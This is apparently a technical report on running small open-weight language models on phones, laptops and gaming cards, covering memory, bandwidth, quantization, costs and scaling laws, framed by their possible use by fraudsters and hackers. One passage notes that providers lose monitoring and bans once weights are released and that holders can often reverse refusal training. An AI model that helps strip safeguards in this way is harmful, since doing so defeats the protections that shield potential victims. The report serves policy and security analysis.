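# Small local language models and the spread of capability: what consumer hardware can run and what it enables for attackers

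## What it means to run a language model on your own machine

A language model is a computer program that responds to a question or an instruction by continuing the text piece by piece. Most people use one through a company's website or app, which sends their questions to a model running in the company's data centre and returns the answers. Many developers also publish models as files that anyone can download, and the smaller ones run offline on a gaming PC, a laptop or a phone. Programmers, researchers and people with confidential documents have good uses for such models. Fraudsters and hackers may also find them useful, because the company that made a model cannot see what people do with it on their own computers.

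### Parameters, tokens and weights

The file that a developer publishes is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values, which together determine what the model writes in response to any input. A model's size is usually given as its parameter count in billions, written B. Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has about 27 billion. Models with more parameters are generally more capable and need more memory and computing power. A "mixture of experts" model uses only a fraction of its parameters, called the active parameters, for each step of writing, but the whole model must still be held in memory.

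Models read and write text in tokens, so their speed is measured in tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word, and is on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model's parameters stay private, and users reach it only through its developer's service. Many writers loosely call open-weight models "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the formal definition of open source AI requires. The difference hardly matters for running a model at home, since the weights are enough.

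A local model runs on hardware that its user controls, with no outside provider involved. In this report, a "small" model has at most about 40 billion parameters, so it fits on one gaming graphics card after compression.

### Download, load, generate

In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described on his blog how he set up Qwen3.6-27B, the predecessor of the Alibaba model above. The full release takes up 55.6 GB, but he downloaded a 16.8 GB version that someone else had already shrunk by quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits and loses some accuracy. freeCodeCamp's *Run and Customize LLMs Locally with Ollama* compares this to compressing a large video so that it plays smoothly on a phone. Developers usually release parameters at 16 bits each, and people who run models at home most often choose versions with about 4.

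Next, a program loads the file into memory. Willison used llama.cpp, a free program that runs on most graphics cards and on ordinary processors. Memory has to hold both the parameters and a record of the conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Willison's computer generated one answer of 4,444 tokens in just under three minutes, or about 25 tokens a second. Once the file is on the disk, all of this works without an internet connection.

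Running a model locally doesn't take much skill either. Pinggy's *Best Local LLM Tools and Models in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, lists several desktop applications that replace the technical steps with a menu of models and a chat window. According to Pinggy, nearly all of them also make the model available to other software through the same kind of interface that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses for its paid service. A program written for OpenAI's service can therefore often switch to a local model with little change. Such programs include agents, which run a model in a loop with tools so that it can act, check the result and act again.

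### Five classes of hardware

Memory is the first limit on what a machine can run, and hardware falls into rough classes by how much it has. The table gives a recent example for each class. The workstation class covers machines costing $5,000 to $15,000.

| Class | Memory | Example from the second half of 2026 | Parameters | Memory the example needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 8 to 12 GB | LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6B | 2.3 GB |
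| Laptop | 16 to 32 GB | Inkling 2 Mini | 26B (3.4B active) | 17–18 GB |
| Single gaming card | 24 GB or more on the card | Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 16–19 GB |
| Workstation | 128 GB or more | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125B (6B active), plus a 51B lookup table | 97–115 GB |
| Data centre | many linked accelerators | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2,400B (95B active) | about 1,200 GB |

The phone figure comes from *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The firm includes a model in its phone tests if the quantized file and the memory needed for a conversation of moderate length together fit in 8 GB, and "phone-class" means the same here. Of the 41 model builds it scored in August 2026, 33 ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. The next three memory figures come from Pinggy, and the last is the number of parameters multiplied by 4 bits.

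A laptop with 32 GB of memory can hold the same 27B model as a gaming card, though it usually writes more slowly. A 16 GB laptop is better suited to smaller models, such as the 12B Gemma 4, which Google says takes up 6.7 GB when quantized to 4 bits. Georgi Gerganov, the programmer who started llama.cpp, wrote in a comment Willison reprints that he had used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for a month and a half for "small mundane tasks", on a Mac and on a PC with an RTX 5090 gaming card.

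The range of models that each device can run also changes. In July 2026, PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) presented a version of Qwen3.6-27B compressed to little more than one bit per parameter. At 3.9 GB, the company says, it fits within the memory limits of an iPhone 17 Pro. Willison (2025) reported that a developer had run Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on two Mac desktops with 512 GB of memory each, at about 15 tokens a second. A free program called Strata spreads Qwen3.8-Flash-Next across the graphics card, main memory and disk of an ordinary gaming PC. All of these involve some sacrifice of money, speed or quality. Pinggy calls the most compressed Strata version noticeably weaker than the 4-bit model in the table. So a claim that a model "runs on" a device means little unless we know how much the model was compressed and how fast it generates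 text.

### What a provider can no longer do

The developer of a closed model keeps some control over every use of it. It can scan requests and answers for signs of crime, block some of them with filters, ban an account, fix a safeguard that users have learned to evade, limit a risky ability to vetted customers, or withdraw the model. These measures are far from perfect, but the developer can improve them after release.

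Developers give up nearly all of their safeguards against misuse when they publish a model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, explains that monitoring, filters and bans depend on control over access, so a developer cannot apply them to every user once the weights are public. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the published weights, but AISI says that people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers reported that safeguards barely hindered them when they evaluated recent open-weight models.

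The loss is also permanent. People can copy the file, share it and run it on private systems, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall a model after release. If the developer discovers a year later that the model is good at something dangerous, it can correct the next version but not the existing copies.

Running a model locally also avoids per-token fees. A commercial service charges by the token, so the cost rises with the number of messages and the payments leave a billing record. The owner of a local model pays only for the machine and electricity, and can leave the model generating text all night.

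Companies other than the developer still have some control over who can use a model after its release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that most users download weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, or run them on servers of companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these. The argument is fair for future downloads and rented computers, but it doesn't apply to a file that is already on somebody's laptop.

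### Why people want local models

Ordinary users like running a model without a provider, and the reason they give most often is privacy. A lawyer can use a local model to summarise a confidential contract, or a clinic to summarise patient notes, without sending the text to another company. Bauer (2026) lists privacy first among his reasons in *Why Local LLMs Matter*, because prompts and query history stay on the computer. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, listed the same benefit in a 2024 report on open models. It also said that open weights let people and organisations with few resources take part in AI research and development, and reduce a few large companies' control of the market.

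Cost is a less clear-cut reason to run a model locally. A local model has no per-token fee or usage limit, which suits someone who has a large, repetitive job and already owns a good graphics card. Someone who would have to buy the card may do better with a hosted service. Setting up a local model also takes time.

Local models are also more dependable. A downloaded model stays the same for as long as its owner keeps the file, whereas providers change their hosted models, raise prices and retire old versions, sometimes breaking products that customers have built on them. A developer at Zed, which makes a code editor, says constant availability is the most important reason to use local models, while admitting that they are slower and less capable than the best hosted ones. Local models also work without an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a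 cassava leaf and get a diagnosis offline, from a model small enough to run on the phone.

Researchers also need the weights because some experiments are impossible without them. Although AISI worries about misuse, it says that part of its own safety research depends on access to the weights of open models. Running a model locally also gives an experimenter control over the conditions. Willison wanted to repeat an old test of GPT-4o, a closed model, that asked for sums with the answers written out in words. He used a quantized Qwen3.8-27B on a desktop machine, because with a hosted model he would have had to trust that it wasn't using a hidden calculator. The model got about 24% of 5,070 sums right with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and 167 of 169 in a shorter run with reasoning on.

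Download counts suggest that demand for small models is large. Models under one billion parameters account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads of models whose size is known, and models above 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's own figures. Downloads are a crude measure, since automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly and many of the smallest models do narrow jobs such as sorting text. Better evidence of interest in capable models for home machines is that Qwen3.8-27B gained popularity on the site faster than any model before it, as reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

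### Small local models and large rented ones

News about "open models" is very often about models that no home computer can run. For example, AISI found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by only a few months, but the open models it tested were GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two very large models that its testers accessed through outside hosting companies. The finding is useful evidence of what a determined group with a budget can rent, but it doesn't directly measure what a laptop can do.

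Model names add to the confusion about what counts as small. Thinking Machines, an American company, released Inkling Small with 276 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*. Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has 594 billion and needs data-centre hardware, according to Faisal (2026) in *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*. Of the Inkling models, only Inkling 2 Mini is small in the sense used here. Alibaba released two models under the name "Qwen3.8" two days apart, one for a gaming card and another almost ninety times its size.

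Small models can also run on a provider's servers instead of locally. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* shows ten companies selling access to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on their own servers. These companies can close a customer's account and usually inspect the traffic, which is why Bauer excludes this arrangement from his definition of "local". Renting a bare server and installing the model oneself falls in between, because the server's owner knows who is paying but may know little about what the model writes.

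An attacker who runs a large open-weight model on rented servers gets more capability but leaves more traces than one who runs a small model at home. Evidence about one setup therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

How much the spread of small local models matters for security depends on which models run at a usable speed on each kind of machine, what those models can do, and whether attackers gain from them. Even a capable model that runs on ordinary hardware may not help attackers much. It may write a convincing fraudulent email but add little for a criminal who has templates that work, or who can get a better email from a closed model by lying about its purpose. We therefore need to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the search engines, ready-made hacking tools and hosted models they can already use.

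## Memory, speed and cost: what each kind of computer can run

The language models a computer can run depend largely on how much memory it has and how many bytes per second its chip can read from that memory. The amount of memory limits the size of the model, and the reading rate, called memory bandwidth, limits how fast the model writes. A few multiplications give estimates of both limits that are fairly close to what testers measure.

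### Memory for the weights

A computer stores each parameter as a number of bits, and eight bits make one byte. So:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits per weight, the weights of a 27B model take 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 billion bytes, or 54 GB, which is more than any gaming card holds. At 4 bits they take 13.5 GB, which leaves 10.5 GB free on a 24 GB card.

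Real files are somewhat larger than this. Willison's 16.8 GB copy of Qwen3.6-27B, for example, uses about 5 bits per parameter. The extra space holds scaling numbers that a quantized file needs and parts of the model that the software keeps at higher precision because rounding would damage them. The estimates below therefore assume 4.5 bits per parameter for a "4-bit" model, or about 15.2 GB for a 27B model.

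### Memory for the conversation

The record of the conversation takes up memory beside the weights. When the model processes a token, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for that token, a "key" and a "value", which the layer consults again for every later token. Recomputing these lists at each step would waste a great deal of work, so the program saves them in a cache. The size of the cache is:

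cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and a "head" is one of several parallel units within a layer. Meta's published configuration for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, lists 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or about 0.13 MB. A conversation of 8,192 tokens needs about 1.1 GB. The longest text the model accepts, 131,072 tokens, needs about 17 GB, nearly four times as much memory as the 4-bit weights.

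The same model may therefore fit on a phone for a short chat but need a 24 GB graphics card for a long document. This matters most for agents, which quickly fill the cache with web pages, program code and the results of their actions. Users can quantize the cache as well as the weights, and some newer designs replace most of the growing cache with a fixed-size summary.

### Why bandwidth limits writing speed

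To produce one token, an ordinary model uses all of its parameters, and the chip has to read every one of them from memory. It then has to read them all again for the next token. This gives a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

NVIDIA makes most of the graphics cards that people use for AI. Its top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second. For a 27B model that takes up 15.2 GB, dividing the bandwidth by the model's size gives a ceiling of about 118 tokens per second.

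Arithmetic limits speed much less than reading the weights from memory does. Generating each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 54 billion operations for a 27B model. At its peak rate of 209.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the RTX 5090 does these in about a quarter of a millisecond, while reading the weights takes 8.5 milliseconds.

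The table applies the formula to several NVIDIA gaming cards.

| Card | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling for a 27B model at 4.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | 62 tokens/s |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 66 tokens/s |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | 896 GB/s | too little room for a conversation |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 960 GB/s | too little room for a conversation |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 118 tokens/s |

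The RTX 3090 dates from 2020, but it is better for running local language models than the much newer RTX 5080 because it has 8 GB more memory.

Laptops and phones have far less bandwidth. A good recent laptop typically has a bandwidth of 120 GB per second, with a chip that reads 128 bits at a time, 7.5 billion times a second. It can run the 27B model at up to about 8 tokens per second. *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google designed Gemma 4 12B to run without dedicated AI hardware. The model's 6.7 GB version could write up to 18 tokens per second on the same laptop, which is faster than most people read. A current top-end phone reads 64 bits at a time, up to 9.6 billion times a second, for a bandwidth of about 77 GB per second. That allows roughly 52 tokens per second from a 2.6B model.

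Long conversations lower these ceilings because the chip has to read the cache as well as the model's weights for every token. On an RTX 5090, the ceiling for Llama 3.1 8B is almost 400 tokens per second with an empty cache, but it falls to about 83 with a full one because the chip would have to read nearly 22 GB per token.

The formula applies only to writing. When a model reads a prompt, it can process many tokens each time the chip reads the weights, so arithmetic speed becomes the main limit. An RTX 5090 running a 27B model takes at least 2 seconds to read an 8,000-token prompt. A laptop chip with a twentieth of the card's computing power would need about 40 seconds before it wrote its first word. Some programs exceed the formula's limit on writing speed by using a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass.

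### Models that use only some of their parameters

Mixture-of-experts models weaken the link between size and speed. In most layers, the bulk of the parameters are in separate blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and sends the token through the few with the highest scores, so the chip can skip the rest.

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. The next token may need different experts, so all 35 billion parameters have to stay in memory, where they take up about 20 GB at 4.5 bits each. But the chip reads only about 1.7 GB per token, so the 120 GB-per-second laptop can generate at most about 71 tokens per second, nine times the limit for the smaller 27B model.

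Tests on a phone show the same trade-off. Liquid AI, a company that makes small models, ran several on Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra. Its *Introducing Pipette* reports that LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which uses 1.5 billion of its 8.5 billion parameters per token, wrote 2.4 times as fast as the 4B version of Qwen3.5. The bandwidth formula predicts about 2.7 times. LFM2.5-8B-A1B still needed 5.29 GiB of memory (5.7 GB) at its peak. Energy use follows a similar pattern. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that on data-centre cards, Mixtral 8×7B, an older mixture-of-experts model, used about as much energy per token as an ordinary 8B model.

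The mixture-of-experts design also makes it more practical to run a model that is too big for the graphics card. An ordinary 70B model takes up about 39 GB. If 28 GB of it sits on an RTX 5090 and the other 11 GB in the PC's main memory, which might deliver 90 GB per second, each token takes about 16 milliseconds for the part on the card and 127 for the rest. That limits the PC to 7 tokens per second, even though most of the model is in fast memory. A mixture-of-experts model with 6 billion active parameters reads about 3.4 GB per token, so it could generate up to 27 tokens per second from main memory alone. This is why a program like Strata can run Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a gaming PC. A disk is much slower than main memory. If the program has to read even 1 GB per token from a disk that delivers 7 GB per second, it cannot exceed 7 tokens per second.

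### Why trillion-parameter models stay out of reach

Reducing the number of active parameters does not reduce the memory needed to hold a model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB at exactly 4 bits per parameter, before overhead or cache. It would fill sixteen RTX 5090 cards, which could together draw over 9 kilowatts, more than the wiring of an ordinary room can supply. Compressing the model to 2 bits per parameter would still leave 250 GB.

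The practical exception is a computer whose processor and graphics chip share a very large memory, like the two linked Macs that ran Kimi K2 Thinking. A wealthy enthusiast can copy that setup, but it is hardly ordinary consumer hardware. Most people will still have to rent access to the largest open-weight models.

### How quantization works

Compression is the main reason that capable models fit on home machines. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes how llama.cpp compresses a model's weights. In its simplest 4-bit format, llama.cpp splits the weights into blocks of 32 and finds one scale for each block. It divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result to one of the sixteen whole numbers from −8 to 7, which fits in 4 bits. To use the weight later, it multiplies the whole number by the scale.

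Suppose the weights in a block lie between −0.8 and 0.7. A scale of 0.1 covers them all. A weight of 0.23 becomes 2.3, which rounds to 2, and the program later restores it as 0.2, an error of 0.03. Now suppose that one weight in the block is −8. The scale has to be 1, and the weight of 0.23 rounds to zero. Small blocks limit the damage, since an unusually large weight reduces the precision of only the other 31 weights in its block. But every block has to store its own scale. A 16-bit scale shared among 32 weights adds half a bit to each, so a 4-bit format uses 4.5 bits per weight.

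Newer llama.cpp formats use larger blocks of 256 weights, split them into smaller groups, and quantize the scales too. Some also store an offset for each group, which helps when the weights don't centre on zero.

Each extra bit doubles the number of available values and so roughly halves the typical rounding error. The steps between neighbouring values are about seventeen times finer at 8 bits than at 4. Errors grow quickly below 4 bits, and at 2 bits only four values remain.

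More careful methods reduce the loss of quality at a given number of bits. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the rounding errors. AWQ runs sample text through the model to find which weights affect the output most, and protects those. Both work on a finished model and need little computing power, so volunteers can quantize a new model soon after its release.

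A developer can also train the model to work well with rounded weights. During this training, the software rounds the weights as they will be rounded in the released file, checks how well the model performs with them, and adjusts the full-precision weights to make up for the loss in quality. This usually gives a better result than rounding after training, but it takes far more computing power and requires suitable training data, so mostly companies do it.

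### How much accuracy quantization costs

Eight-bit models are almost as good as the originals. Kurt describes llama.cpp's 8-bit format as very close to 16-bit and says people often use it as a reference.

At about 3 bits, the loss in quality depends on the format. Kurt tested Llama 3.1 8B on five benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, following instructions, general knowledge and truthfulness. The 16-bit model averaged 69.5. The smallest 3-bit version, which cut the file size by 77%, averaged 65.5, and a slightly larger one, which cut it by 73%, averaged 68.8. The smallest version's mathematics score fell the most, from 77.6 to 68.3, while its common-sense score barely changed.

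Kurt's tests used a model that answers fairly directly. Many recent models first write out a long chain of reasoning, which gives small errors more chances to build up. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit reasoning models with 4-bit and 3-bit versions. The table shows its results for two Qwen3 models and two quantization methods. The reasoning score averages six tests of mathematics, science, programming and multi-step problems, and the general score averages three simpler tests.

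| Model | Bits and method | Reasoning score | General score | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 72.5 | 63.7 | – |
| | 4, GPTQ | 71.6 | 60.7 | +12% |
| | 4, AWQ | 73.2 | 63.3 | +8% |
| | 3, GPTQ | 67.1 | 61.0 | +49% |
| | 3, AWQ | 45.7 | 60.3 | +276% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 | 74.8 | 73.0 | – |
| | 4, GPTQ | 74.6 | 73.0 | +4% |
| | 4, AWQ | 74.1 | 71.7 | +14% |
| | 3, GPTQ | 74.7 | 71.3 | +19% |
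| | 3, AWQ | 68.4 | 68.7 | +33% |

At 4 bits, a good method lowers scores very little. At 3 bits, the 4B model loses much more accuracy than the 30B one, and the losses are far larger on reasoning than on simpler questions. The method also matters. Plain rounding to 4 bits lowered the 4B model's reasoning score to 61.2. These tests were fairly small, with 100 questions for most benchmarks and only 30 for the hardest mathematics, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful and do not show that AWQ improved the 4B model.

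The last column shows a drawback that accuracy scores don't measure. Quantized models often reason for longer before they answer, repeating steps and rechecking results. On one set of problems, Lian and colleagues' 4-bit version of the 4B model took 292 seconds, compared with 285 for the 16-bit original, even though it should have produced each token 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) also finds that quantization makes overthinking worse, and proposes a way to reduce it without retraining. Lian and colleagues had mixed results from changing the prompt or the way the model picks tokens, and saw more promise in training the model to account for rounding.

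All this makes 4 bits a sensible default for home use. On a phone or a small graphics card, the choice between a large model at 2 or 3 bits and a smaller one at 4 is harder. PrismML's Bonsai 27B is the extreme case, compressed to 3.9 GB. By the formula, it could generate about 20 tokens per second on a phone, but having the same number of parameters as the 16-bit original does not guarantee the same ability.

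### Calculated and measured speeds

Real machines fall short of the ceiling because software adds some delay and no chip sustains its full rated memory speed. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models of up to 7B on an RTX 4060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card with a bandwidth of 288 GB per second. TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, generated more than 325 tokens per second. If the model was stored at 4 bits, as is usual with the software used in the test, the ceiling is about 465 tokens per second, so the card reached at least 70% of it.

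Willison got 25 tokens per second from a 16.8 GB model file, which implies that his computer was reading at least 420 GB per second, several times what an ordinary laptop can do. People who report good speeds "on a laptop" are often using an expensive one.

Phones are the best-documented class of computer. Artificial Analysis and Liquid AI timed how long each model took on an iPhone 17 Pro to read a 1,024-token prompt and write 256 tokens. LFM2.5-2.6B took 8.0 seconds, including the time spent reading the prompt, so it wrote at least 32 tokens per second, against a calculated ceiling of 52. Two 9B models took more than 25 seconds and wrote around 10 tokens per second or slightly more, against a ceiling of 15. They needed 6.9 GB of the phone's 12 GB of memory, leaving little for the operating system and other apps. The mixture-of-experts model LFM2.5-8B-A1B finished in 5.7 seconds despite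 its size.

The formula is less accurate for some models. Nanbeige4.2-3B generated only 14 tokens per second, less than a third of the speed predicted from its parameter count. It also used 4.0 GB of memory, compared with 2.3 GB for the 2.6B model, so it probably handles much more data per token than expected for a 3B model.

A 256-token answer is also short for a reasoning model, and a phone that can run such a model may still be too slow to benefit from its reasoning. Across Artificial Analysis's phone benchmarks, Qwen3.5 9B wrote 74.5 million tokens and Gemma 4 E4B wrote 5.2 million, though their overall scores were within two points. At 55 tokens per second, a 64,000-token chain of reasoning takes about twenty minutes, and a cache of that length does not fit in a phone's memory. When the firm limited each model to the tokens it could write in one minute, Nanbeige4.2-3B fell from joint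 first place to well behind much faster models because it ran out of time before it finished reasoning.

The Galaxy S26 Ultra has the same 12 GB of memory as the iPhone, but Liquid AI advises against comparing speeds between the two. Liquid AI's software used the graphics chip on the iPhone and the ordinary processor on the Samsung, because no stable graphics software for Android was consistently faster. Beebom's *I Tested On-Device AI on Android and iPhone*, a test of one small Google model on four phones, also attributes Android's weaker results more to software than to hardware. Better software could therefore make Android phones faster at running models without new chips.

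Comparisons on the same phone are more reliable, and they show the effect of the cache. When Liquid AI lengthened the input on the Galaxy from 256 to 4,096 tokens, Granite-4.0-350M kept 34% of its writing speed, while a version of the same size that uses a fixed-size summary in most layers kept 78%. Liquid AI waited for each phone to reach an acceptable temperature before every timed run, so a phone that has been generating text for an hour in a pocket will probably be slower.

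### What the hardware and electricity cost

Graphics cards have become much more expensive. The RTX 5090 once sold for under $2,000, and the research group Epoch AI still gave a price below $2,500 when it compared single-card models with the frontier. By 15 November 2026, the cheapest one at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. The card makers Asus and Gigabyte blamed a shortage of memory chips when they raised prices in January 2026, and The Next Web reports that a second round of increases later reached even their entry-level cards. Earlier in the rise, Windows Central's *Standalone RTX 5090s now cost at least $4,800* reported that a whole PC could cost less than the card inside it.

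Higher prices slow the spread of new hardware, but they don't affect people who already own a suitable card, laptop or phone. At November's prices, the sixteen cards needed to run a trillion-parameter model would cost over $105,000, not including the computers to put them in.

Electricity costs much less than the graphics card itself. Zähl and colleagues measured about 0.27 joules per token for a 0.5B model and up to 8.6 times as much for the 7B Mistral, or 0.08 to 0.66 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per million tokens for the graphics card alone. A 0.8B model used unusually large amounts of energy per question when its reasoning mode was on, because it wrote so much more. A 27B model on an RTX 5090, writing 75 tokens per second at the card's full rated power of 575 watts, would use about 2.1 kWh per million tokens, which costs about 26 cents at 12 cents per kWh. The card would write about 2.4 billion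 tokens in a year of running nonstop at that speed, so its purchase price would add almost $2.80 per million tokens.

Serving many requests together uses less energy per token, because each time the chip reads the weights, it can compute the next token of every request in the batch. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured 42 watt-hours per million tokens, or half a cent of electricity, when one RTX 5090 handled 32 short requests at a time with gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With a 27B model, long documents and four requests at a time, the figure was 864 watt-hours. Batching doesn't help one person chatting with a model, but it does help someone who wants thousands of short messages, which makes it relevant to fraud and propaganda. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates that a single older chip could handle most of the harmful campaigns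 it simulated.

The table summarizes the calculations, which are for one user at a time. Apart from the phone, the speeds are half to four-fifths of the bandwidth ceiling, in line with most of the tests above. The workstation has a bandwidth of 256 GB per second. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* puts the power draw of phones at 2 to 20 watts. The other electricity figures are based on assumed draws of 30 to 60 watts for the laptop, 575 for the gaming card and 100 to 200 for the workstation.

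| Class | Hardware price, late 2026 | Largest practical model at 4 bits | Tokens per second | Electricity per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, 12 GB | often no extra purchase | 9B | 10–15 | 0.04–0.6 kWh |
| Laptop, 32 GB | often no extra purchase | 35B (3B active) | 35–55 | 0.15–0.5 kWh |
| Gaming card, 32 GB | from $6,599 for the card | about 40B (speed and electricity for 27B) | 60–95 | 1.7–2.7 kWh |
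| Workstation, 128 GB | $5,000–15,000 | 125B (6B active) | 40–60 | 0.5–1.5 kWh |

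## How training puts more ability into fewer parameters

A device's memory limits how many parameters a model can have, but developers keep getting more ability out of the same number. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) compares its new models with Gemma 3 27B, from the previous generation. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma 3 27B scored 42.4% and the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3%. Gemma 4 E2B, which fits on a phone, scored 43.4%. By Google's count, E2B has a tenth of the older model's parameters, but this excludes large lookup tables that bring the total to about 5B. Part of the improvement comes from a reasoning mode that Gemma 3 lacks and that uses more tokens per answer. Much of the rest comes from changes in training.

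### More data than is cheapest for the developer

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Until 2022, most developers chose larger models. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

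For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best balance between parameters and training tokens for a given amount of compute. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70B-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, beating Gopher by more than 7 points.

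*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for someone who wants the lowest error from a fixed training budget. The ratio does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards or for memory limits, such as the 24 GB on a graphics card. A developer who wants a good model of a given size should keep training well past the point where a larger model would have reached lower error with the same compute.

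Developers now routinely train models on more data per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio calls for. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022, and by August 2025 recent models were trained at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The table behind that trend, Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, lists 286 tokens per parameter for Llama 2 7B in 2023 and 554 for Qwen2.5-32B in 2024. The trend looks steeper than it would if Epoch AI counted all the parameters a user has to store, rather than only the active ones. Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model, has 484 tokens per active parameter but about 16 per stored parameter.

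The smallest models are trained on far more tokens per parameter. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a 300-million-parameter model for phones trained on about 4.1 trillion tokens, or nearly 14,000 per parameter.

### Can a 7B model catch a 70B one?

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text.

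The constants in the 2022 paper are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give a loss of 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.9367. A 7B model has a parameter penalty of 0.1827. To reach the same loss, it has to bring its data penalty down to 0.0640, so:

D = (410.7 ÷ 0.0640)^(1/0.28) ≈ 40 trillion tokens

That is about 5,700 tokens per parameter, and nearly three times Chinchilla's training compute. But a 7B model needs about 126 billion fewer operations than a 70B model to generate each token, so it would use less compute overall, including training, once its users had generated roughly 9 trillion tokens.

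But the answer depends heavily on the constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in one of the 2022 paper's charts and refitted the formula. It found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding the constants for print had made the fit worse. The new fit is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. The table shows what each set of constants implies for a 7B model and for a 27B model, the size that fits on a gaming card.

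| Constants | Loss of the 70B model | Lowest possible loss at 7B | Tokens a 7B model needs to match | Tokens a 27B model needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 1.937 | 1.873 | 40 trillion | 3.0 trillion |
| 2022, unrounded | 1.921 | 1.879 | 106 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| 2024 re-estimate | 1.974 | 1.999 | no amount is enough | 6.4 trillion |

Under both the printed and the re-estimated constants, cutting the parameters from 70B to 7B adds about 0.10 to the loss. Training on unlimited text would have lowered Chinchilla's own loss by 0.163 under the printed constants, but by only 0.075 under the re-estimated ones. A 7B model could therefore match Chinchilla by training on enough additional text if the printed constants are right, but if the re-estimate is right, its loss would stay higher even with unlimited text.

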